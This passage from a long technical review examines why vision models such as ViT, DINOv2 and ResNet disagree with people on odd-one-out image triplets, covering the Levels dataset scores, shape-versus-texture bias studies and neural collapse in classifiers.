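In the *Nature* paper, DINOv2 matched people on 51.24% of the THINGS triplets and ViT-L on 34.84%. So DINOv2 made the human choice and ViT-L didn't on at least 16.4% of triplets, and probably many more, since ViT-L will have matched people on some that DINOv2 missed.

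To test whether models share their non-human choices, one could take the triplets on which two models both differ from people and count how often the models pick the same image. Only two images are left in each of these triplets, so the models would agree half of the time by chance. Even agreement well above 50% might not show that the models share a peculiarity, because one of the two remaining images is often the second most popular answer among people, and both models may be picking that one.

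Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues measured how often each pair of networks made the same choice across all triplets, and found that networks with similar vectors also chose similarly. Networks with the same design, training images and training goal chose so similarly that the survey averaged their results in one analysis. These networks match people on only about half of the triplets or fewer, so they must also share many of their non-human choices. This supports the stronger claim within a family of closely related models, but not across families.

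In the *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the base models' similarities with one another and found that models with different training goals organise images quite differently, especially the supervised classifiers. The models' odd-one-out scores support the claim that base models fall short of the human ceiling, and this comparison suggests that they don't all do so in the same way. The diffusion study supports only the claim about low scores, as does the Gemini test for the weaker of its two models.

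*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, from May 2026, is the most detailed study of what vision models have in common. It covers 162 models, including convolutional networks, transformers and a few other designs. For each model, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair among 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each object, and then summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a number, zero or higher, on every dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they have high numbers on the same dimensions. One dimension might pick out animals, and another things of a certain colour.

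The researchers matched the dimensions of every pair of models and measured how closely each dimension corresponded to its match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with all other models, the dimensions scored from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the analysis on one model typically reached only 0.84, so 0.54 is a substantial overlap. Neither a model's number of adjustable settings nor its accuracy at naming ImageNet photographs made a reliable difference to how much it shared with other models.

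People then looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension in a sample of 1,059. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped objects that were related in meaning and sometimes also looked alike. People could find no pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions. The researchers also split each model's dimensions into a more shared half and a less shared half, and used each half separately to predict human odd-one-out choices. Predictions from the more shared half were right 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less shared half.

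The study found that the dimensions vision models share widely are more human than the rest. The opposite would be expected if the models all departed from human judgment in the same direction, so the finding suggests that a good part of each model's departure is its own. Triplets on which most models pick the same image and people pick another therefore look less typical than Lampinen and Greff's example implies. Models could still share some departures. Dimensions that people described as purely visual were about as common among the widely shared as among the rest, so models could all rely too much on colour, for example. They could also share the dimension for animals and all give it too little weight. But the less shared dimensions contribute just as much to a model's similarities as the widely shared ones. On a close triplet they could easily change the model's choice, and not necessarily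 to the same image in every model.

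## At which level of category is the mismatch largest?

Vision models differ from people most when the three pictures show three different kinds of thing, such as a fox, a starfish and a cat. When two of the pictures show the same kind of thing, most models pick the same odd one out as people. The main evidence comes from Levels, a dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected because earlier sets of human choices didn't separate broad comparisons from narrow ones.

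### The design of Levels

The team recruited 508 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The session took about 45 minutes and had 330 triplets, with up to 15 seconds for each, plus 16 easy check triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed. The team dropped 19 people who got fewer than 90% of the check triplets right, 9 who ran out of time on more than ten trials, and 7 who didn't finish, which left 473.

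Five people saw each triplet, which works out to a little under 30,000 triplets. With five answers, researchers can usually identify a majority choice and see how many people agreed on it, which they can't do with the single answers in THINGS.

The photographs come from ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds. To avoid showing participants too many dogs, Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped the categories into 717 broader classes, one of which contains all the dogs, and gave each class the same chance of being drawn. If a class contained several categories, they picked one at random and took from it as many photographs as the triplet needed.

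A coarse-grained triplet could show a fox, a starfish and a cat, which belong to three different categories. A fine-grained triplet could show three starfish. A class-boundary triplet could show two starfish and a fox.

The names are slightly misleading. A fine-grained triplet shows three photographs of the same breed of dog, for example, rather than three different breeds. When all three show starfish, people have to go by details such as colour, the number of arms in view, or whether the starfish is on sand or in someone's hand. Class-boundary triplets are less subtle than their name suggests. The third photograph comes from another of the 717 classes, so two poodles are more likely to appear with something unrelated, such as a teapot, than with something as similar as a wolf.

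Coarse-grained triplets are the most varied. Some have two animals and a vehicle, some have three animals, and some have three things with nothing obvious in common. The published results give a single score for all of them.

### Scores at each level

The scores below show how often base models picked the same image as most participants. They come from the supplement to the preprint by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

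| Base model | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (ImageNet labels) | 40.08% | 51.30% | 92.23% |
| ViT-B (ImageNet labels) | 36.10% | 46.04% | 88.73% |
| ViT-L (ImageNet labels) | 35.45% | 40.75% | 93.67% |
| CapPa ViT-B | 42.99% | 49.36% | 70.37% |
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.88% | 53.44% | 81.96% |
| SigLIP So400m | 50.24% | 57.27% | 90.42% |
| DINOv1 ViT-B | 52.44% | 62.92% | 90.09% |
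| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.38% | 57.72% | 89.74% |
| One person against the majority of the others | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

ViT-L has the sharpest contrast. It has the best class-boundary score of the eight models and the worst coarse-grained score, only two points above guessing. (The text of the *Nature* paper gives ViT-B's coarse-grained score as the lowest, but ViT-L's is slightly lower in the table.)

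Part of this contrast arises because coarse-grained triplets are harder for both people and models. People score 27 points lower on them than on class-boundary triplets, while ViT-L scores 58 points lower and DINOv2 scores 32 points lower. The extra drop relative to people is therefore very large for supervised classifiers such as ViT-L and fairly small for DINOv2, the best self-supervised model.

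Learning ImageNet's categories from labels helps ViT-L on class-boundary triplets, but labels aren't necessary, since both DINO models learned without them and scored about 90%. Only CapPa, which learned to write captions, is far behind, scoring 17 to 19 points below humans at every level.

On average, the eight models score 17 points below people on coarse-grained triplets, 14 below on fine-grained and 2 below on class-boundary. Seven of them fall further short on coarse-grained than on fine-grained triplets, although ViT-L's two shortfalls are nearly the same. The exception is DINOv2, which is 5 points below people on coarse-grained triplets and 8 below on fine-grained. DINOv1 is the best of the eight on fine-grained triplets by a clear margin, at only 3 points below people.

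These results only partly support how Muttenthaler and colleagues summarise the problem. They write that models capture the similarities people see among closely related things, such as different breeds of dog, but capture broader relations much less systematically. Most models can keep one category apart from another, as their class-boundary scores show. But most do poorly on the fine-grained triplets, and Levels doesn't test how models relate one breed to another, because no triplet contains two breeds.

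Larger classifiers do worse at both harder levels. From ViT-S to ViT-L, the coarse-grained score falls by about 5 points and the fine-grained score by more than 10, while the class-boundary score rises slightly.

Joshua Peterson and his colleagues collected similarity ratings for one mixed set of images and five sets from single broad categories such as animals, which allows a second comparison between levels. For five of the seven models that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested, the rank correlation with people's ratings was higher within the single categories than in the mixed set (0.234 against 0.092 for ViT-B, for example, and 0.474 against 0.299 for DINOv1). It was lower within the single categories for DINOv2 (0.462 against 0.479) and SigLIP (0.329 against 0.386).

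These ratings separate broad from narrow comparisons at a different point than Levels does. A fox, a starfish and a cat are a broad comparison in Levels, because they belong to three categories, but a narrow one in the ratings, because all three are animals. So the ratings suggest that models have the most trouble relating animals to things that aren't animals. The fox and the starfish may not be a typical example of that difficulty.

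### What the human scores mean

The last row of the table shows how often one held-out person matched the majority of the other four. A model gets a point for matching the majority of all five, so the last row isn't the maximum a model could score.

The effect depends on how the five people split. If all five picked the same image, a held-out person always matches the rest. If three picked one image and two picked another, holding out one of the two leaves a majority who disagree with that person, and holding out one of the three leaves a two-two tie. The table assumes that a coin toss settles such ties.

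| How five people split | Held-out person matches the others | Model picking the most popular image |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 100% |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 100% |
| 3–2 | 30% | 100% |
| 2–2–1 | 0% | No single most popular image |

The more people disagree, the further the human score falls below the highest score a model could get. People disagree most on coarse-grained triplets, so the base models' shortfall there is probably larger than the comparison with people suggests.

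Another possible target is the best score that any vision model reached, including those retrained on human-like choices. That score is 68.60% on coarse-grained triplets, 62.92% on fine-grained and 94.24% on class-boundary. By this measure, all eight base models, even DINOv2, fall furthest short on coarse-grained triplets. The measure isn't neutral, though, because the human choices behind the retraining were also mostly broad comparisons.

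### How long people take, and how unsure models are

People also took longest on the coarse-grained triplets, which suggests they found them hardest. The median response time was 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine-grained and 3.25 for coarse-grained. The difference between the last two is small but consistent across participants. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that people take longer when they have to weigh several visual properties and aspects of meaning against each other.

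A model that represents images as people do should be unsure about the triplets on which people hesitate. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities and computed the rank correlation between this entropy and human response times.

The correlation between the base models' uncertainty and how difficult people found a triplet ranged from −0.014 to 0.184 for coarse-grained triplets, from 0.047 to 0.160 for fine-grained ones, and from 0.208 to 0.432 for class-boundary ones. So a base model's uncertainty about a coarse-grained triplet barely predicts whether people find it difficult.

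People also slow down when they are tired or distracted, so no model's correlation with response times could reach 1. But this noise can't be the main reason for the low correlations on coarse-grained triplets, because models retrained on human-like choices reached about 0.5 on the same triplets.

### Lizards near fruit

In a base ViT-B, the representations of lizards lie close to those of some plants and fruits. This is an example of how a model can do well on class-boundary triplets but badly on coarse-grained ones.

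Suppose a triplet has two photographs of green lizards and one of a cucumber. Even if the model places both lizards near the cucumber, it picks the cucumber, as people would, as long as the lizards are nearer to each other. Now replace one lizard with a dog. If the remaining lizard is nearer to the cucumber than to the dog, the model picks the dog, while most people would probably still pick the cucumber. The model places lizards near each other in both cases, but it gets the second triplet wrong because it doesn't place them near other animals.

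This fits ViT-B's scores of 88.73% on class-boundary triplets and 36.10% on coarse-grained ones. ViT-B was trained to name categories, which requires it to separate lizards from dogs but not to place the two groups near each other.

Lampinen and Greff illustrate the same problem with a map of a classifier's representations. Animals, food and furniture are mixed together on it, and a buffalo, a spider and some grass appear side by side. The map shows only two dimensions, so things that are far apart in the full representation can appear close together. The low coarse-grained scores are better evidence because they use every dimension.

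The *Nature* paper doesn't give distances for the lizards or the number that lie near plants. Their position also doesn't show whether texture, colour or background is the cause.

### Could human disagreement explain the low scores?

Most people agree on the starfish, but people agree less on coarse-grained triplets than on any other kind. The way the human score is calculated implies that at least 46% of class-boundary triplets had five identical answers. For coarse-grained triplets, the share is at most 62% and probably much lower. A low average on coarse-grained triplets could therefore come from triplets like the one with the lemons, the telephone booth and the gazelle, where no answer is clearly right.

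The direct check would score models only on the coarse-grained triplets that people agreed on. Muttenthaler and colleagues don't report such scores in the *Nature* paper or the preprint's supplement.

Human disagreement is unlikely to explain ViT-L's low overall score of 35.45% on coarse-grained triplets. If 30% of these triplets have a clear answer and ViT-L performs at chance on the rest, that score means it matches people on only about 40% of the clear triplets. The match rate would be about 55% if 10% of the triplets were clear, and about 37% if 60% were. In each case, ViT-L would miss many triplets on which people agree.

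The result is different for DINOv2, which scores 57.38%. If 30% of triplets were clear, a model that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score 53%. So DINOv2 could be matching people on every clear triplet and disagreeing with them only where people also disagree with each other. It could also be missing some clear triplets and scoring higher on the others. The average doesn't show which is true.

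Born's *Data Repository for the "Levels" dataset* provides both the source and processed data, so anyone could run the direct check. The simplest version would use only the coarse-grained triplets with five identical answers. Five people guessing at random would all pick the same image in only one of every 81 triplets, so nearly all the triplets in this test would reflect a real human preference.

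## Do models choose by background colour and texture?

Lampinen and Greff say most vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as background colour and texture. Agreement scores can't test this. Testing it requires changing one of those features, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the model picks a different odd one out.

For example, the invented network with two numbers per image picks the cat as the odd one out when the surface feature shared by the fox and the starfish has a weight of 2 and the mammal feature shared by the fox and the cat has a weight of 1. If someone recolours the fox so that its surface number drops to 0, the fox's similarity to the starfish falls from 2 to 0. Its similarity to the cat stays at 1, so the starfish becomes the odd one out. If the fox and the starfish had been similar for some other reason, recolouring the fox would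 have made no difference.

The network's part of this experiment is easy to run, since it needs edited photographs but no participants. However, any edit can change a close choice, so researchers would also have to try edits that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one meadow with another. They would have to show people the edited photographs too, because people sometimes choose by colour, and the claim is that models do so more often.

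Lampinen and Greff don't report a test like this. Other researchers have approached the question less directly. Some have used statistics to work out which properties explain people's and networks' choices on natural triplets. Others have edited photographs and had networks name the object rather than pick the odd one out.

### The properties behind the choices

In 2020 Martin Hebart, Zheng and colleagues showed in experiments with people that the properties researchers recover from human choices are interpretable. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues later used that study's labels for such properties.

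In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of analysis to VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They computed the network's representations of 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 for each object. Then they drew 20 million triplets at random and recorded the network's odd one out for each. For the human data, they used the 4.7 million THINGS choices.

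The analysis starts by giving each item a list of 150 non-negative numbers, one per dimension. A computer adjusts the lists until the softmax formula predicts the recorded choices as well as possible. The method also pushes most of the numbers towards 0, on the assumption that only a few properties matter for any one object, and drops dimensions that matter for hardly any object. Mahner and colleagues ended up with 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The human dimensions explained about 91% of the variance in similarity that could be explained given the noise in the answers.

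Two members of the laboratory then rated each dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic (to do with meaning), a mixture of both, or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed on 82% of these ratings, and a third rater settled the rest. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people. VGG-16 and the four other networks that the team checked had larger proportions of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, although the difference was smaller for CLIP.

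A dimension can exist without affecting many choices, so Mahner and colleagues also measured which ones mattered. For 10 million triplets, they removed one dimension at a time from the fitted lists and recorded how much the probability of the choice changed. They counted the dimension with the largest effect as the most relevant for that triplet. For people, this was usually a semantic dimension, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered more for VGG-16. In a sizable share of triplets, people and the network picked the same image based on different dimensions.

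This is the best evidence that networks and people weigh different properties in the odd-one-out task itself. But it doesn't show that the networks choose by colour and texture, because "visual" also includes shape. The network's visual dimensions included "round" as well as "green" and "white", and the analysis found that the network is sensitive to boxy and tube-like shapes. A network that grouped objects by their outlines would also count as visual on this measure.

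Mixed dimensions are also hard to interpret because the scores alone don't show which features of the photographs the network used. One of VGG-16's dimensions was "green and organic". Since plants are usually green, the network may have grouped these photographs by their colour, by what they show, or by both. It also had a dimension close to the human one for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. Perhaps cages scored high because photographs of animals often include them, or perhaps mesh scored high because it has a fine, regular pattern like scales.

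Mahner and colleagues also checked the ratings without relying on human raters. They tried to predict each dimension from numbers that a language program had computed for the objects' names. Semantic dimensions should be easier to predict from words than visual ones, and they were. When comparing people and networks, however, the main text reports a similar pattern of visual bias in networks, whereas the supplement reports a "very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks". The check also left out the mixed dimensions, which make up much of the difference between people and networks. It is therefore better evidence for the sorting of dimensions into visual and semantic than for the claim that networks have more visual ones.

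Mahner and colleagues came close to running the missing experiment. They fitted a formula that predicts a photograph's value on each dimension from the network's internal numbers, which let them compute values for edited photographs. They turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved, and changed the background of a photograph of a manhole. The values mostly rose and fell as they had predicted. However, these are single examples, and the researchers measured only the dimension values. Putting the edited photographs back into triplets would show whether the odd one out changes as well.

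### Shape against texture

The idea that vision models rely on surface appearance comes mainly from experiments on naming objects. The best known is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), by Robert Geirhos, Patricia Rubisch and colleagues. Many researchers had assumed that CNNs (convolutional neural networks) recognise objects by combining edges into larger and larger shapes. Geirhos and colleagues proposed that texture matters more to these networks than overall shape.

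In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur both belong to a cat, so a correct label doesn't show which one the network used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes two more, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. People almost always labelled the images by shape, while the four networks tended to go by texture, giving labels such as elephant, can and clock.

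This became the standard test of whether a network is biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that its design favoured the result:

- The textures contain more than texture. They carry over colours and pieces of outline from the original object.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does.
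- Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The first objection is convincing for the aeroplane, because its "texture" consists of clock faces and a network that answers "clock" may be recognising their shape. The objection is less convincing for elephant skin. The second objection applies to all the images and could matter a good deal, since convolutional networks pool information from the whole picture.

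The icons probably matter less. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a more recent experiment that also combined one object's shape with another's texture, but told participants which of the two to name. When only the outer contour showed the shape, people were right on 87% of trials when asked for the shape, but on only 56% when asked for the texture.

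The same experiment gives less clear results for networks. On average, its five top-performing networks gave the label for the shape on 35% of trials and the label for the texture on 27%, so they went by shape slightly more often. The researchers still call them considerably more texture-biased than people, but the tests were different, because nobody told the networks which feature to name. It is safer to conclude that the networks were poor at recognising the shapes. Even if either label counts as correct, they got only 61% of trials right, compared with people's 87% for shape alone.

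### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues object more generally to testing models on images with conflicting features. Such an image shows which feature determines a network's answer when two conflict, but the network may not need that feature to recognise an ordinary photograph. The researchers therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy dropped.

They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. They cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them, using 9 squares to disturb the overall shape and 36 to disturb local shape, meaning the outlines of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to grey. Twenty people saw each photograph in only one version, for a fifth of a second, and picked a category from a list of names instead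 of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the twelve networks kept.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
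| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Cutting photographs into 36 squares and shuffling them reduced every network's accuracy the most. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that Geirhos and colleagues may have mistaken this for a texture bias. The shuffled photographs are their strongest evidence, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each square intact. A network that needed only texture should have stayed accurate, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. In a further test, networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

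But the comparison between shape and texture isn't quite fair, because the edits differ in strength. In the paper's measurements, smoothing left about half of the fine detail, whereas shuffling 36 squares left about a fifth or less of the edge structure. These two quantities can't be compared exactly, but a larger loss of shape should cause a larger drop in accuracy. Shuffling also creates new edges where the squares meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits weaken features without eliminating them and can add artefacts.

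There are two smaller problems. Most of the 800 photographs were those that a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, so they may be unusually easy for networks. Also, a network's answer counted only if its probability was above 0.5, which penalises less confident answers. When the researchers counted the most probable category instead, the ResNet-50 with basic training still kept more of its accuracy after smoothing (84%) than after shuffling (36%).

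The table also shows that this ResNet-50 relies on texture more than people do. Smoothing reduced its accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about 2%. So "not biased towards texture" means that texture isn't the main thing the network uses. The network can still use texture more than people do, which is closer to Lampinen and Greff's claim.

Texture matters more for some categories than for others. Burgert and colleagues found that 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet categories depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive pattern, were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape. The training images also matter. The same type of network relied much more on texture when the researchers trained it on aerial photographs, where a field or a housing estate has a typical pattern but no typical outline.

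The two versions of ResNet-50 show that training can change what a network relies on even if its design stays the same. Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith reached a similar view in 2020. Burgert and colleagues summarise their study as finding that texture bias comes mainly from the training goal and from how training alters the images, for example by blurring them, and less from a network's design. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, a 2026 position paper, Ali Kayyam of the chip company BrainChip argues instead that the bias of ordinary convolutional networks is rooted in their design and that more data won't remove it. The two ResNet-50s count against the strongest form of this view, but the modern one still falls well short of people on the shuffled photographs.

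The design that Burgert and colleagues criticise may be more relevant to the odd-one-out task. A triplet puts features in conflict, because the fox can resemble the cat in one respect and the starfish in another. A network might name a fox correctly when its colour is removed and still group it with a starfish because of its colour. Results from removing features therefore can't rule out that surface features decide many triplets.

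### Whole outlines

The two sides of the dispute agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Texture and local shape are both found in small parts of an image, and there is good evidence that many networks make poor use of the image as a whole.

The largest recent comparison is a study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues, described by the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*. The team altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and tested people and more than 200 networks on them. Some images were plain black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, and others were filled with many small objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes.

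In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reports He's conclusion that today's models are not nearly as human-like as people often assume.

These answers are understandable, because crossword puzzles, chain mail and nematodes are all ImageNet categories, and a field of small crosses looks a bit like a crossword or chain mail. The networks seem to have classified the images by the pattern and not by the outline around it. This fits both sides of the dispute, since rows of crosses are a texture and each cross is also a small shape. It does show that a pattern can override an outline when the two conflict, and the texture explanation depends on this. However,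 neither news report gives the number of images the networks got right, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

Image-text models did better overall in the study by Kato and colleagues, but they lost their advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue available. Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP was almost exactly as accurate as people on shuffled photographs, relative to its accuracy on the originals. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because shuffling a photograph and filling an image with small objects disturb shape in different ways, and Burgert and colleagues tested only one CLIP model. The results suggest that testing one kind of edit isn't enough to show that a model uses shape as people do.

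Smaller studies have looked at the same weakness. *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea that networks are sensitive to an object's local contours but have no access to its overall shape. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) rearranged animal silhouettes so that local features stayed the same but the overall arrangement was wrong. They concluded that networks don't share people's sensitivity to the arrangement. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* tested 50 people and over a thousand models on objects broken into disconnected fragments. People stayed highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most models were close to guessing.

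Some evidence points the other way. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, scrambled features to test whether networks use the features' spatial arrangement, and argue that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. But this doesn't show that networks rely on those relations after ordinary training.

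Weak sensitivity to overall shape could affect a network's odd-one-out choices. People can pair the fox with the cat by body shape alone. If a network barely detects body shape, that similarity counts for less and other similarities count for more. The network might then choose the cat as the odd one out even if it gives colour and texture no special weight.

### Texture, colour and background separately

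Lampinen and Greff's phrase "background color and texture" can mean the colour and texture of the background, or it can mean the colour of the background and the texture of the object. The evidence is different for each meaning.

Texture has been tested in the most experiments, nearly all of them on naming. They support the view that many networks rely on texture more than people do, but there is little evidence that this lowers agreement in the odd-one-out task. If it did, networks that rely less on texture should agree with people more. CLIP partly fits this pattern, since smoothing hardly affected it and image-text models do well on clear triplets. EfficientNet does not fit, although it kept 89% of its accuracy after smoothing, more than either ResNet-50. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that EfficientNets and AlexNet had the lowest odd-one-out accuracy for almost every human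 property, even after the researchers had fitted a linear transformation to human choices. The two studies may have used different versions of EfficientNet, so the comparison is rough.

Texture is also an unlikely explanation for the starfish triplet. Foxes and cats have fur and starfish don't, so a model that went by the animals' texture should pair the fox with the cat, as people do. Colour could be a better explanation if the fox and the starfish were both orange, and so could background if it was similar in their two photographs.

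The naming experiments suggest that colour has a small effect. Without colour, the ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 8% of its accuracy and ViT lost about 2%. But colour may matter more to similarity than naming accuracy shows. Cars come in many colours, so a network that has to name cars learns to give a red one and a blue one the same label, but it can still place the red one closer to a strawberry. VGG-16's dimensions for "green" and "white" show that colour affects which images the network groups together. These studies give no figure for how much more the network does this than people do. A simple first test would be to convert the THINGS photographs to grey, recompute a network's choices and count how many change.

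The evidence on background is the thinnest. Burgert and colleagues never changed the background alone, and their shuffling mixed pieces of the background with pieces of the object. In 2020, Kai Xiao and colleagues put objects from ImageNet photographs on different backgrounds and found that this often made networks mislabel them, but they didn't measure similarity. The evidence on similarity is the single photograph of a manhole that Mahner and colleagues edited.

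A 2017 study by Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggests that background isn't the whole explanation. All the objects were on plain grey, but networks still predicted people's similarity judgments no better than simple models based on categories did. Newer networks might do better.

The evidence on how people treat backgrounds is better. The instructions for the THINGS task told participants to focus on the object, which might give them an unfair advantage over a network that receives no instructions. Mahner and colleagues tested this by giving 300 triplets to two groups and collecting 80 answers per triplet from each. They told one group to focus on the object, as usual, and the other to focus on the entire image. After they excluded people who had answered too fast, 622 participants remained. Answers correlated about as strongly between the two groups (0.872) as within the object group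 (0.874).

So people seem to give backgrounds little weight even when asked to look at the whole picture, or else the backgrounds in these photographs rarely affect how similar the objects look. A network computes its representation from the whole photograph, including the background. Unless training has taught it to discount the background, a similar beach or patch of grass can make its representations of two photographs more similar.

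## Why might training leave broad categories so weak?

The usual training goals reward a network for telling categories apart, but not for placing related categories near each other. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues make this argument about both classifiers and models like CLIP in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023). For example, an ImageNet classifier has to separate tabby cats from 999 other categories to do well. Its training goal doesn't directly encourage it to put tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons.

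### What the loss depends on

A training goal takes the form of a loss, a number that a computer tries to make as small as possible. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss. The network computes a score z for each of C labels, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If y is the correct label, the loss for one photograph is

−log [exp(z_y) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C))]

The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.105 whether the other 0.1 goes to "dog" or to "truck". Suppose someone swapped the positions of all dogs and all trucks in a trained network's representation, along with the settings for the two labels. If there were equally many photographs of each, the total loss would stay the same, but cats would now be as close to trucks as they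 used to be to dogs.

Models like SimCLR and CLIP use a contrastive loss, which has a similar form but replaces the label scores with the similarities between an image and its possible partners, divided by a small constant called the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.05 and a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.1 to a caption about a dog. Raising the second similarity to 0.2 changes the loss by only about 0.000005. So once unrelated things are far apart, their exact distance barely affects the loss.

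Networks still group things by broad category to some extent. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues think this is partly because related things look alike and partly because of tendencies built into the networks. They cite earlier work suggesting that ImageNet models capture a broad category only when its members look similar. Such models would then group cats with foxes, but not lizards with dogs.

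### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how classifiers arrange categories when training continues after they label nearly every training photograph correctly. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image collections, including a reduced version of ImageNet. During this training, the representations of each category's photographs moved towards their average, the class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from the average of all the photographs, with equal angles between them as measured from that average. The researchers called this neural collapse.

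The size of the angle follows from simple algebra. Suppose that each of the C class means has length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c. Measured from the overall average, the class means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is 0. That squared length is also C + C(C − 1)c, because each mean has a dot product of 1 with itself and c with each of the others. So

c = −1/(C − 1)

With three categories, the cosine between any two is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it is about −0.001, almost a right angle, and it is the same for cat and dog as for cat and truck.

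In this ideal case, three images from three different categories are tied. The softmax gives each a probability of one third, and any small differences from incomplete collapse decide the choice. This link between neural collapse and odd-one-out choices is inferred from the geometry, not measured.

The inference fits some of the Levels results. Two photographs from one category would lie almost on the same point, which would make class-boundary triplets easy. Three photographs from one category would be almost equally similar to one another, so fine-grained triplets should be hard. ViT-L's scores have this pattern.

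There are several reasons to doubt that real classifiers come close to a tie, though:

- Collapse is gradual. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), it begins before a network labels all its training photographs correctly and continues slowly afterwards.
- Collapse on training images may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that it failed to do so for a ResNet-18 trained on a small image collection. The THINGS photographs are new to these classifiers, and many show objects that have no ImageNet label.
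- A thousand equally spaced class means need 999 dimensions, and ViT-B has only 768. It can approach the ideal arrangement but can't reach it.
- The formula applies to distances from the overall average. Researchers usually compute odd-one-out choices without subtracting that average, which can break ties.

VGG and ResNet networks, two of the three types that Papyan and colleagues tested, pick the same odd one out as people in about half of the THINGS triplets. So the differences that remain in these networks must contain a good deal of information that people also use.

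One comparison of losses gives the argument some support. In the survey by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, the ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing scored about five points lower on THINGS than the one trained with ordinary cross-entropy. Label smoothing sets a small, equal target probability for every wrong label, so training pushes the model to give "dog" and "truck" equal probabilities for a photograph of a cat. That should weaken broad categories further, which fits the lower score. But a penalty on the size of the label scores also lowered the THINGS score by about three points, so equal targets may not be the reason.

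Neural collapse can't explain the mismatch in self-supervised models, which are trained without labels. The argument about contrastive losses applies to some of them, such as SimCLR, but not to Barlow Twins and SwAV, which agree with people even less.

The argument from the loss also doesn't explain why the leftover differences should be in colour and texture. If training leaves the broad arrangement open, any kind of visual similarity could determine it, including body shape. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues suggest that contrastive models may instead inherit their broad arrangement from their random starting settings. One could test this by training the same model from several random starts and comparing the copies on triplets where they differ from people. The copies should mostly make the same choice if colour and texture decide these triplets, but often differ if the starting settings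 do.

### Is the category information missing?

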